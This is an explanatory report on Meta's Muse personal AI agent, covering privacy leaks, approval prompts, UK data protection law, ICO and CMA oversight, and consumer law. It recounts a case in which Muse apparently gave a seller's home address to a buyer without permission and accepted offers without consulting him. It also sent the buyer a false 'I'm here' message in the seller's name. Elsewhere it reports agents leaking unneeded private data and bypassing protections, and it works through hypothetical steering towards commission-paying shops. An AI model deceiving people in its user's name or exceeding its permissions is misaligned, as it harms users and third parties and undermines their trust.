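Once Muse has chosen a pair, it has to give the shop the personal data needed for delivery: a name, an address and perhaps a phone number. But by then it may have read much more. If an email mentions that the sister is recovering from an operation and cannot get to the door quickly, the agent might try to help by adding this to the delivery instructions, which would give her medical information to the retailer and the courier.

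Zharmagambetov, Guo, Evtimov and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, designed *AgentDAM* to measure whether agents use private information that they do not need for a task. They wrote 246 tasks for agents to complete on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for managing software projects, and included some of this unneeded information in each task's background material. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all used it some of the time, although nobody was attacking or trying to trick them. Instructions to think about privacy, with worked examples, reduced the leaks.

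The researchers also found that watching an agent carry out a whole task gives a more realistic picture than questioning the model about privacy. This seems important for anyone checking such a product before launch. A model may well correctly label a medical condition as sensitive, then copy it into a form because the form has a notes box.

As with the shopping experiments, the models are old and the private information was planted, so we can infer little from the test about how often Muse overshares. But one case of it doing so is well documented. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, and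 Muse immediately said yes. They agreed a price, and Muse sent him Robb's address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!"

Robb was not there and did not know anyone was coming. Usman waited for 20 minutes and left. An hour later Muse sent him an apology for having been "tied up". Usman thought throughout that he was talking to Robb, who did not find out what had happened until the next day.

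Robb told the Guardian that he had entered his address as the pickup location but had never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse had accepted low offers without consulting him. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given. Muse later wrote to Robb, "I never asked for consent", but this should not settle the matter, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The audit trail that Meta says Muse keeps would be much better evidence.

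It is understandable that the software might share a pickup location, since the buyer needs it at some point, but a person running the sale would have checked first that the seller would be in. The false message from the doorstep is harder to excuse. Muse told a stranger something untrue in Robb's name, which is different from a leak or a misread setting, and left a family standing outside a building at night.

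### The approval prompt

Muse has to stop and ask for the user's approval before paying for the headphones, as Meta says it does before other sensitive actions such as sending an email. This is one of the main safeguards Meta advertises, so users' protection depends heavily on whether they read the prompts.

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them by reflex, which is why Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

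The AI company Anthropic found that users of its own agents approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it reports that the more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. However, the approval rate would also be high if the agents mostly proposed sensible actions. The figure also comes from professional tools, where a user may face dozens of prompts in a day, and a personal agent that buys things like headphones would probably prompt its user less often. It would be more useful to know how many bad proposals people approved, but that can't be worked out from the 93% figure.

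Older research on phones and browsers is more relevant. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Android phones then showed a list of permissions before users installed an app. Only 17% of people in each group paid attention to the list, and just 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

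But people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox. People carried on past warnings of malicious software or fraudulent websites only about a tenth of the time in Firefox and a quarter of the time in Chrome. They carried on past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's encryption certificate, which often appeared on safe sites. So people seem more likely to stop for a prompt that is rare, clear and usually right than for one that keeps interrupting them for no reason.

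Neither study involved AI agents, and both are more than a decade old, but they suggest that Meta is right to save its prompts for things that matter. They also suggest that a prompt for each purchase is probably among the better ones, because it comes at a natural moment and people understand what spending £120 means.

Even a user who reads every word can only judge what is on the screen, though. Suppose the prompt shows the product, the price, the seller and the delivery date:

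- If Muse has picked the wrong model, or something over budget, the user has a good chance of noticing.
- If the shop is fake, the user sees an unfamiliar name, which proves nothing. They may also assume that Muse has already checked it.
- If Muse passed over a better pair because it was in the wrong column, the prompt will not help, because it shows the winner and not the losers.
- If Muse has already read private messages, or put the sister's operation in the delivery notes, the prompt may not mention it at all.

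The purchase prompt is therefore a decent check on mistaken purchases, a weak one on fraud, and almost no check on biased choices or what happens to the data. The regulators' concerns ran in roughly the opposite order, with biased choices and data ahead of mistaken purchases.

The Robb case shows another limit of approval steps, which can protect someone only if the system recognises that approval is needed. By Robb's account, Muse accepted an offer and gave out a home address without asking for his approval, perhaps because the software treated these as ordinary chat messages within a job he had already handed over. Emails and purchases, Meta's two standard examples, are easy to recognise, but an agent can disclose the user's address to a stranger in any text box.

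### Payment

If the user approves, Muse pays. In the United States, it can do this through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and Muse pays them with a method the customer has already saved. For other shops, Link creates a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Stripe describes this arrangement for American consumers, and payment in the UK may work differently.

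A single-use card stops a shop that steals the card number, or anyone who later breaks into the shop's records, from using the number again. It also limits what a confused or manipulated agent can spend, since it covers only the approved purchase. It does not help if the approved purchase was itself the fraud, so the fake shop that offered the headphones for £89 still receives the money.

Link's purchase protections may then help. Meta lists free cover for lost or damaged items, refunds if the price drops, and a return guarantee, all on "eligible purchases". An order that never arrives might count as lost, but whether a purchase from a fraudulent shop is eligible would depend on the small print. Paul reported before the UK launch that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what their agent does. This may be one of the terms Meta changed for the UK after talking to the CMA, and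 the law may limit its effect anyway.

### What stays behind

The headphones arrive on Saturday, and Muse now has a record of the sister's address, her birthday, roughly what her brother spends on her, and whatever else it read during the task. She has not agreed to Muse collecting this information and may not know that Muse exists. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things and can disconnect a service at any time. Disconnecting stops future access, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that there is "no taking back" what an agent has already seen, and that it can be unclear how developers store older data.

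Meta's own use of the data depends partly on the user's settings. By default, the company can use what people ask its models, and users have to opt out if they do not want their conversations to help train those models. This matters a great deal because most people never change default settings.

Muse contains no adverts, and Meta says it does not share conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this separation is a policy Meta could change, not a property of the system. Meta plans to offer a "Confidential VM", which it had promised for the end of 2026. Only the user would hold the key, which SiliconANGLE explains would keep everyone else, including Meta, out of the virtual machine. For people who use it, part of Meta's promise would then depend less on policy and more on the system itself.

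The promise covers what users tell Muse and what Muse stores. Users could easily miss that it does not obviously cover what the headphone shop does with the order. Many online retailers routinely send sales data to Meta to measure how well their adverts work, and Meta did not say in its announcement whether orders placed through Muse are any different.

Stored conversations can also leak in more ordinary ways. In October 2026 Meta suspended a feature that let people share their Muse chats, after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some of which contained internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Any website with a "share" button can have this sort of fault, which had little to do with artificial intelligence, but people tell an agent things they would not post on a website.

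The most alarming posts in the Reuters investigation raised the possibility that Muse was mixing up its users. Employees described receiving messages about childcare they had not asked for and orders they had not placed. One man mostly talked to his Muse about fishing weather and tides, but it suddenly told him the balances of two bank accounts, to the cent. He had never mentioned banking to it and feared that it was sending him someone else's details.

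Meta said that the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of these messages, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which account was right. An exact figure such as $2,722.58 does not prove that a balance was real, because a language model can invent one as easily as a round number. If the balances were real, the separation between users on which Muse's design is built had failed somewhere. If they were invented, nobody's privacy suffered, but few people would want to trust an agent that makes up bank balances with a budget.

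Meta later added, in a reply to TechCrunch, that its staff test versions of Muse that the public does not have, and that the tests are meant to find such problems (reported in Ukrainian in Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*). This is a fair point, and some of the faults may never have reached a customer. But it does not account for the Signal case, which outside testers reproduced.

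None of this shows how often Muse goes wrong. The posts came largely from a group that exists for reporting problems, so they were bound to be negative, and two dozen is a small number beside more than 10 million downloads. Even a low failure rate could matter at that scale. Meta says around a quarter of account holders use Muse each day. If every download had led to an account, that would be some 2.5 million people, and a fault that affected one in 100,000 of them would affect 25 people a day. The CMA's online form should bring in more cases from Britain, but, like the employees' posts, those cases won't show how often Muse fails unless Meta also tells the regulators how many tasks went right.

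## Data protection: what building privacy in requires

Several of the faults that Meta's employees described arose because Muse had access to more than its user realised. Data protection law tries to prevent this by regulating how companies design their products. Paul Arnold's call for privacy "from the outset" restated a legal duty that has applied in Britain since 2018.

Article 25 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Data protection by design means the controller must design safeguards into a product and maintain them for as long as the product uses people's data. Data protection by default means that, before the user changes any setting, the product should use only the data it needs for each specific purpose. That limit applies to how much data the product collects, what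 it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it.

Article 25 lets a controller take account of cost, the available technology and the risk to people, so a start-up whose agent reads restaurant menus has to do less than a company whose agent reads millions of inboxes. This flexibility is sensible, but it means a company cannot be certain it has done enough until the ICO or a court decides.

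The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, also gives a practical reason to start early. Companies may otherwise embed practices that are "difficult to explain, control or change later". If a company builds an agent that relies on searching the whole inbox, many of its features may stop working if it loses that access.

### What this means for an agent's design

The most important choice is probably how much the agent can access. An agent could have permission to read and send any email indefinitely, or only to read messages from one company until a particular job is finished. Muse already offers read-only access and permissions that expire. Compliance with Article 25 depends on which permissions a user gets without changing the settings. If Muse really could read Android notifications by default, as one Meta employee told another, that is hard to reconcile with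 data protection by default.

It may also raise a problem under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR). These are best known for cookie banners, but they apply more widely to companies that read information stored on someone's phone or computer. A company generally needs the user's consent, unless reading the information is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for or another exception applies. Notifications arguably fall under the same rule.

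Retention is more awkward, because memory is part of what makes an agent useful. An agent chasing a late parcel needs the order number until the parcel arrives, and perhaps for a few weeks afterwards in case of a dispute. It does not need to keep the forty other emails it read while looking for the number. In its January 2026 Tech Futures report on agents, the ICO expressed concern, as Wiggin noted, about systems that keep information "just because it might be useful in the future". That does not make memory unlawful. A maker could have its agent ask before remembering a fact about another person, or let such facts expire.

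Training needs a separate choice, because carrying out a task and improving the next model are different purposes. Under the UK GDPR, consent requires a positive act, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A company can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, so a training setting that is on by default is not automatically unlawful, but the company cannot claim that users consented simply because they left it on.

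Removing an email's traces from a trained model is also much harder than deleting the email from a server. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports the ICO's concern about growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, including email signatures and passwords.

Finally, the agent should keep a log of what it read, what it sent and on whose instruction. Without one, nobody can work out whether a case like Matt Robb's was caused by a software fault or a permission he had forgotten about. The log itself contains personal data, so it is better to record that the agent opened a message than to copy the message. Users also need one obvious place to revoke access, and revoking it should ideally delete what the agent has already copied. In January, the ICO said it hoped to see innovations including better tools for monitoring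 and auditing agents, and better permission structures.

### A reason to hold the data

A controller must have a legal ground, called a lawful basis, for each use of personal data. This is often easy for the user's own data, because the company can say that it needs the data to provide the service in its contract with the user, or it can ask for consent. Neither works well for other people whose data is in the user's inbox, because they have no contract with the company and it has never asked for their consent. For their data, the company will probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that it needs the data for a legitimate aim and that those people's interests do not outweigh that aim.

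The controller must also collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. This rule, called purpose limitation, is difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent because its maker does not know what users will ask for. A purpose such as "to help you with anything" is too vague to specify much. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents fundamentally challenge privacy laws, which depend on assumptions about consent and purpose that open-ended systems undermine.

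Some of an agent's functions are much harder to justify than others. "Find my order number" is a specific purpose, and clearer than much of what companies write in their privacy notices. Problems arise when the agent keeps what it found for an unknown future task, or looks through messages for jobs nobody has given it. A maker could reduce the problem by treating each task as a separate purpose, with its own access and expiry date.

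The rule of data minimisation then applies to each task. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises it as processing only the information needed for the task. The *AgentDAM* experiments suggest that telling a model to be discreet will not be enough, since instructions reduced the leaks but did not end them. It is safer to keep unnecessary data away from the model.

A controller needs a further legal condition to use "special category" data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sex life. For a consumer product, this condition will usually be explicit consent. Agents make this rule harder to follow because they can infer such facts as well as read them. Regular orders from a pharmacy may reveal an illness that the user has never mentioned. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, a summary from a society for technology lawyers, includes these inferences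 among the risks the ICO identified, along with the concentration of data in personal assistants.

Inferences count as personal data even when they are wrong. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), the ICO expects the accuracy required to depend on the risk of harm, and warns that techniques for improving accuracy do not eliminate hallucinations. So even if Muse invented the bank balances it gave the man who liked fishing, Meta might still have a data protection problem, though it would concern accuracy rather than a leak.

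### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how the controller will reduce them. The ICO requires an assessment for new uses of AI that involve another risk factor, such as sensitive data or large-scale processing, so an agent that reads inboxes will almost certainly need one.

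The timing of an assessment matters as much as its contents, because one written the week before launch probably comes too late to change the product much. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO also expects organisations to work out, before they start using data, how they will explain that use.

The maker of a general-purpose agent can assess each kind of access it gives the agent, such as reading email, sending messages or opening health apps, even though nobody can assess every task the agent might do. It can repeat the assessment when it adds another kind of access. The law already requires a review when the risk changes, which supports the regulators' message to ministers that firms should reassess products that gain new abilities.

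If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the ICO before going ahead. This is one of the few cases where the law requires the early talks the regulators want. Arnold did not mention such a consultation when he described the ICO's contact with Meta. Companies have no general duty to publish their assessments, so outsiders have little way to judge how carefully a company considered the risks.

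### Decisions that no person makes

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, changed the rules on automated decisions. Its main data protection changes came into force on 5 February 2026, well before Muse reached the UK. Stevens & Bolton point out that the Act does not expressly deal with AI agents, but its rules on automated decisions can still apply to them.

The Act relaxed the rules on decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a loan, and are made without meaningful human involvement. Previously, an organisation could make these decisions only if a contract required it, another law authorised it, or the person had given explicit consent. It can now use most lawful bases, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for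 decisions that use special category data.

Choosing a pair of headphones is not a significant decision in this sense. A more likely example is a lender's software rejecting an application that a personal agent submitted. The lender must still give the applicant the new safeguards, even though an agent was involved.

It is less clear whether the safeguards apply when an agent makes a serious decision for its own user, such as cancelling their home insurance to save money. They cover decisions made by a controller or on its behalf, and an agent's maker could argue that the decision was the user's. That argument seems weak if the user knew nothing about the decision. A prompt that clearly explains what will happen would help, but tapping "approve" by reflex may not count as meaningful involvement.

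The ICO has not finished updating its guidance to reflect the Act. According to the compliance software company NAVEX, the ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The ICO is also writing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In mid-November it still described this guidance as forthcoming.

### An agent in the inbox

Suppose a woman booked a holiday cottage for herself and two friends. She cancelled when one friend went into hospital, but the rental company never paid the £240 refund it owed her. She connects her email to an agent and types, "Get my money back for the cottage."

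The agent needs the booking number, the cancellation date, the amount and the refund terms. A search for "cottage" also finds a long conversation about the friend's illness, the other friend's bank details (they were splitting the cost) and the owner's mobile number. It may find an email from an aunt who is selling a different cottage because of her divorce. None of these people has agreed to let an agent read about them.

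The woman herself owes them nothing under the UK GDPR, because the law exempts people who use data for purely personal or household reasons. The exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the agent. If one company makes the whole product, the responsibilities probably look like this:

| Step | Whose data | Likely controller | Design choice that reduces the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
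| The user connects her inbox | Anyone who has written to her | The email provider for the mailbox; the agent's maker for its access | Limit access to one sender or booking, and end it with the task |
| The agent searches | The user, both friends, the aunt, the owner | The agent's maker | Run the search inside the email service and pass on only close matches |
| The agent reads the results | The same people, including the friend's health and the other friend's bank details | The agent's maker | Extract the four facts and discard the rest |
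| The agent writes to the rental company | The user, and anyone the agent mentions | The agent's maker for sending; the rental company for what it receives | Show the user the full message before it goes |
| The agent remembers the task | Anyone in its notes | The agent's maker | Keep a short log, and ask before remembering facts about other people |
| The maker trains a new model | Anyone in the training data | The agent's maker | Leave private messages out |

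The roles become more complicated when several companies are involved. A firm that rents its language model to the maker is a "processor", with fewer duties than a controller, if it handles the emails only on the maker's instructions. If it keeps the emails to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. Two companies that decide together how to use the data are joint controllers. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a 2024 consultation, explained that joint controllers need not share responsibility equally but must agree who does what.

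These roles matter to the friend in hospital, who would need to know who to ask if she wanted a copy of her data or wanted it deleted. A controller must also be able to show that it complies with the law, and the ICO says this depends on allocating the roles accurately. Lewis Silkin (2026) says companies should settle the roles for each layer of an agent system and write them into their contracts.

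The friend's illness is the hardest part of the example. Her health is special category data, and the user cannot give explicit consent for her. A separate condition for legal claims might cover mentioning the illness if the rental company's terms promise refunds on medical grounds, but it would be much harder to use it to justify keeping the whole conversation, let alone training on it. Email providers have stored messages like this for decades, but they mostly store and deliver them, while an agent interprets a message and may repeat it to a stranger.

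Companies that obtain personal data indirectly must normally tell the people concerned, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An agent's maker would surely argue that it cannot contact everyone in every inbox, and that argument would probably succeed. The maker would still have to protect these people in other ways, including by publishing the information. Arnold said that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, and the wider public presumably includes people like the friend. She has no Muse settings to adjust, so her protection depends almost entirely on how the maker has designed the product.

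Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has taken the firmest public position on this. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, warned that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know that an agent could read their messages. Several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages accessed through agents or similar tools after the DPC objected.

The Commission considers such training incompatible with the EU's GDPR. It did not name the companies, and its position does not bind the ICO. But British and EU law are worded much the same on most of these points, so any company that wanted to train on British users' inboxes would have to explain why the UK should reach a different conclusion.

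### The ICO's work in October and November

The ICO began its autumn work on agents on 8 October, when it announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had chosen eleven companies for scrutiny, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. It paused its work on the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

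The companies committed to give clearer information, make it easier for people to exercise their rights and assess their safeguards more rigorously. Two examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are fairly modest. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple agreed to add detail to its privacy documents, including on the filters that keep some data out of training. Better documents are useful, but these commitments mostly concern model training and would do little for the woman's friend once an agent had opened the inbox.

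The ICO also admitted that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with the law and with data protection by design, and said it was raising this with the government. This is awkward because the regulator expects companies to build privacy into agents from the start, but accepts that they may struggle to do so for the models inside them. That difficulty does not excuse poor choices about permissions or retention, which are mostly within the maker's control.

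By then the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. According to Stan, agents had bypassed protections or reached outside systems in some of the reported cases. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, told companies that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

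On the same day, the ICO opened its call for evidence on agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document with six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, lawful processing, and fairness and purpose limitation. For each theme, the ICO set out the difficulty, what it expects of organisations and what it wants to learn from them. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform the statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

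The questions give a good idea of what the ICO thinks "built in" should mean in practice. Rijo's later article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), counts 30 requests for evidence. Eight concern transparency, including summaries after a task that show users what the agent did and whose data it used. Five concern security, including keeping sessions separate and keeping logs that identify the agent responsible for each action and reveal any tampering. The ICO also asked for real examples of how firms decide whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose.

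The ICO also asked what developers should tell the companies that deploy their agents, and whether legal uncertainty had delayed any products. It acknowledged that many of these problems need technical and organisational solutions as well as policy. That seems realistic, because even if a regulator requires a reliable log, engineers still have to design one that works when an agent passes parts of a job to other agents.

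The ICO published *AdTech 3.0* on 13 November. Its main conclusion was that AI agents do not create new data protection duties for online advertising, although they may change how organisations meet existing ones. Muse contains no adverts, but some findings still apply to it. The ICO warned that systems can combine conversations with other signals to infer things people have not disclosed and would not expect a system to work out. It also told organisations to get evidence of how their suppliers handle data, instead of relying on labels or contractual promises alone. A retailer that connects its shop to Muse would be wise to follow this advice.

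The call for evidence closed on 20 November, four days before Meta launched Muse in the UK, so the ICO had no time to turn the responses into guidance before the first mass-market product arrived. It had, however, published initial expectations for consumer agents that month, in a notice titled *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*. The word "reminded" fits the ICO's position that the duties already existed.

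### Meta's monitoring scheme and the possible fines

The only measure the ICO has announced specifically for Muse is a monitoring and reporting scheme that Meta has committed to voluntarily. According to Arnold, it will let the ICO "scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback" as they develop.

The ICO's announcement leaves out the terms that would show how demanding the scheme is:

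- how often Meta must report, and for how long
- which incidents it has to include, and how quickly
- whether the ICO can examine logs or test Muse itself
- whether anyone will publish the results
- what happens if Meta changes its mind

Some of these gaps matter less because the ICO also has compulsory powers. It can order a company to provide information, and companies must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of discovering it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The scheme should therefore be most useful for problems that fall short of a reportable breach, such as users who repeatedly misunderstand a permission. Whether this is enough depends a lot on the unpublished terms.

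If the ICO found that Muse broke the law, it could order Meta to change the product or stop using certain data, and could also fine it. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of people's rights or of the main principles, such as data minimisation. Breaches of Article 25 or Article 35 alone have a lower maximum of £8.7 million or 2%. A badly designed product will often breach the principles too, so the higher maximum may apply.

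Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, which would put the two limits at roughly $8 billion and $4 billion. The ICO has never fined anyone on that scale. Its largest fine up to the end of 2025 was £20 million, against British Airways in 2020, after hackers stole customers' data. An order to change how Muse works might well concern Meta more than a £20 million fine.

### Objections to Muse's data collection

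Privacy campaigners began objecting to Muse well before it came to the UK. On 2 October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, published *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* by its senior counsel, Calli Schroeder. The article describes Muse as a product marketed to "collect as much data as possible", with those words crossed out and replaced by a milder description of helping users. Schroeder wrote that many people suspected Muse was another attempt by Meta to gather personal data.

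Meta's general answer to such criticism is that users control Muse through its permissions and settings, and that their data stays out of Meta's advertising systems.

If Meta keeps its promise about advertising, that answers the most obvious suspicion, since it makes most of its money from adverts. But EPIC's complaint is also about how much Muse collects, and Meta's answer on that is weaker. Muse becomes more useful as people connect more of their lives to it, so Meta has a commercial reason to encourage this even if it never uses the data for adverts. The settings help only the users who find them, and the employee whose Signal messages Muse had read did not know there was anything to switch off. The settings also do not help the people who write to Muse's users.

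None of this proves that Muse breaks UK law. An agent that does many jobs will legitimately need a lot of data, and a user may be happy with the exchange. Campaigners would have a stronger case if they could show that Muse collects data its tasks do not need, or keeps data after those tasks end. The ICO is much better placed than EPIC to find out, provided the monitoring scheme gives it access to the right records.

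Schroeder also objected to the word "agent", because it may lead people to think the software has a duty to act in its user's best interests. Data protection law requires Meta to use people's data fairly, but not to ensure that Muse finds them the best price.

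## Consumer and competition law: whose interests the agent serves

Consumer law does not require Muse to find the best price either. Traders in Britain can pursue their own interests as long as they do not mislead people, put unfair pressure on them or hold them to unfair terms. A shop assistant may recommend the more expensive kettle, and nobody expects a supermarket to mention that a rival is cheaper. Proposals for a legal duty of loyalty would go further than these rules.

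These rules matter more for a personal agent than for a shop assistant, because the agent's maker is inviting people to stop checking for themselves. In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), the CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It might steer people towards products that earn its maker more but suit them less, and the steering would be harder to notice the better the agent knew them.

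### What the maker can claim and leave out

The main rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose ban on unfair commercial practices came into force in April 2025. The two kinds of unfair practice most relevant to agents are misleading actions and misleading omissions. A misleading action gives people false information or presents true information deceptively. A misleading omission leaves out or hides information that people need for an informed decision, or supplies it too late to be useful.

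Either is generally unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Besides paying, this includes deciding whether to buy at all, on what terms, and whether to keep the product afterwards.

The CMA does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. This matters for agents because experiments have found biases that their makers may not have known about, such as a preference for whatever is in the top row. A company that advertises "impartial" recommendations could therefore make a false claim by accident. Advertising that an agent "always finds the best price" is even riskier if the agent searches only the shops that have signed up with it.

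The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, says businesses are responsible for an agent's actions as they are for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The guidance still shows how the CMA interprets the law, which a company facing a CMA investigation would want to know.

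The CMA wrote the guidance mostly for businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. Three of its four examples are a marketing campaign, refund requests and customer service. Only the fourth, a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals, resembles a personal agent. The CMA expects this service to return accurate results that match what the customer asked for. The service must also make clear how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

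The guidance does not settle how the Act, which protects consumers, applies when a dishonest shop tries to mislead a personal agent rather than a person. An invented five-star rating is false whether a person or an agent reads it, and a user who approves the purchase has relied on it indirectly. The case is harder when a shop rewords an honest description because the new wording makes a particular AI model more likely to choose the product. The shop has told the user nothing untrue, but the user may still end up with a worse product. The CMA would probably look at the effect on the user, since its paper *Agentic AI and consumers* says that effects on consumers' decisions matter more than the novelty of the technology.

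In its guidance, the CMA also wants someone with appropriate experience to regularly review an agent's exchanges with customers, which may conflict with privacy. A shop can easily do this with its refund chatbot, but a personal agent's exchanges include details of its users' private lives. If Meta introduces its planned Confidential VM, which would lock the company out of a user's data, Meta would not be able to read these exchanges at all and would have to rely on testing, complaints and whatever records users agreed to send.

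The CMA can now also punish breaches itself, where it previously had to take a company to court. These powers cover unfair contract terms as well as unfair commercial practices, according to an OECD document. Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for a misleading claim, whether a person or an AI system made it. For Meta, the maximum would be about $20 billion on its 2025 revenue, more than twice the highest fine the ICO could impose, though an actual fine could be lower. The CMA began using these powers by investigating eight businesses and sending advisory letters to 100 others, according to its March 2026 blog post *AI and collusion*.

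### A £30 loss and a £17 commission

Suppose a user asks an agent for a good dehumidifier under £350. The agent finds two that are equally good. One costs £310, from a shop that pays the agent's maker nothing. The other costs £340, from a shop that pays a 5% commission. (The figures are invented and are not Meta's.)

| The agent picks | Buyer pays | Agent's maker receives | Shop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
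| The £310 model | £310 | £0 | £310 |
| The £340 model | £340 | £17 | £323 |
| Difference | £30 | £17 | £13 |

The buyer loses £30 if the agent picks the more expensive model. The agent's maker gets £17 of this, and the remaining £13 is how much more the second shop keeps than the first would have.

Few buyers would notice. If the agent did this with one purchase in ten, buyers would lose an average of £3 per purchase, and they might still save money overall compared with shopping for themselves. Over a million purchases, though, they would lose £3 million and the maker would gain £1.7 million.

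The agent's maker has a reason to favour the more expensive model mainly because the two shops pay different rates. If both paid 5%, it would earn £15.50 on the cheaper model and £17 on the more expensive one, so steering the buyer would earn it only £1.50 more. A flat fee per order would remove that difference too. Meta earns a fee from transactions through Muse, though this does not show that Muse ranks products by fee. An investigator would want to know whether the rate varies between shops and whether Muse treats shops that pay nothing differently.

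The £340 model might also be the better choice. If it is quieter and the buyer would pay £40 more for that, the agent has served them well. Only the buyer can judge whether the difference is worth £40, which is a good argument for disclosing commissions instead of banning them.

What the maker must disclose depends partly on the request. If the user had asked for the cheapest dehumidifier, picking the £340 one would simply be wrong, and a notice about commission would not put it right. With the looser request, the maker should probably tell the user three things before they approve the purchase:

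- that the shop pays a commission
- that the commission affects which products the agent recommends, if it does
- how much of the market the agent has searched

A paragraph in the terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. The CMA said on the day Muse launched that people need "the right information at the right time", and for a purchase that means on or before the approval prompt. The maker probably does not have to state the exact £17 sum. The agent may not have to mention the £310 model either, but omitting it would be risky for a company that advertises how much its agent saves people.

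That second point limits what disclosure can do. A buyer who learns about the commission but not the cheaper model knows they might be overpaying, but can't tell by how much. It would be far more useful for the agent to show the best alternative that pays no commission, which it has already found.

A buyer who discovers the difference later can usually still cancel the purchase. People who buy goods online generally have 14 days after delivery to do so for any reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Using an agent should not remove that right. But the right does not cover train tickets or hotel rooms for particular dates, which are among the things people most want agents to book.

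### Terms about who is responsible

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 governs the contract between the user and the agent's maker. Under the Act, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind consumers, even if they agreed to it. These rules can apply even when the product is free, as Muse is for most users.

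Companies still have a lot of freedom over the price and the main subject of the contract, because a court cannot assess either for fairness if the relevant term is clear and prominent. An agent's maker can therefore charge £5 or £50 a month. The rules mostly affect terms that people do not read, especially those about what happens when something goes wrong.

Before the UK launch, Meta's terms reportedly made users responsible for everything their agent did. Such a term seems reasonable if someone asks for two concert tickets, approves the order and then regrets it. It seems much less reasonable if the agent buys twenty, because the company can inspect and repair the software and the user cannot. A term broad enough to cover the twenty tickets might well be unfair, even if the company promised to enforce it only in cases like the first.

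In a case study of a shopping and finance agent, the CMA lists clear liability "if agent acts outside customer instructions" among the possible safeguards. This is a sensible basis for liability, but instructions to an agent are often vague. A user who types "sort out my broadband" may be surprised by a new two-year contract, and the company could argue that they had asked for it. Mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, another safeguard in the case study, would prevent many of these disputes.

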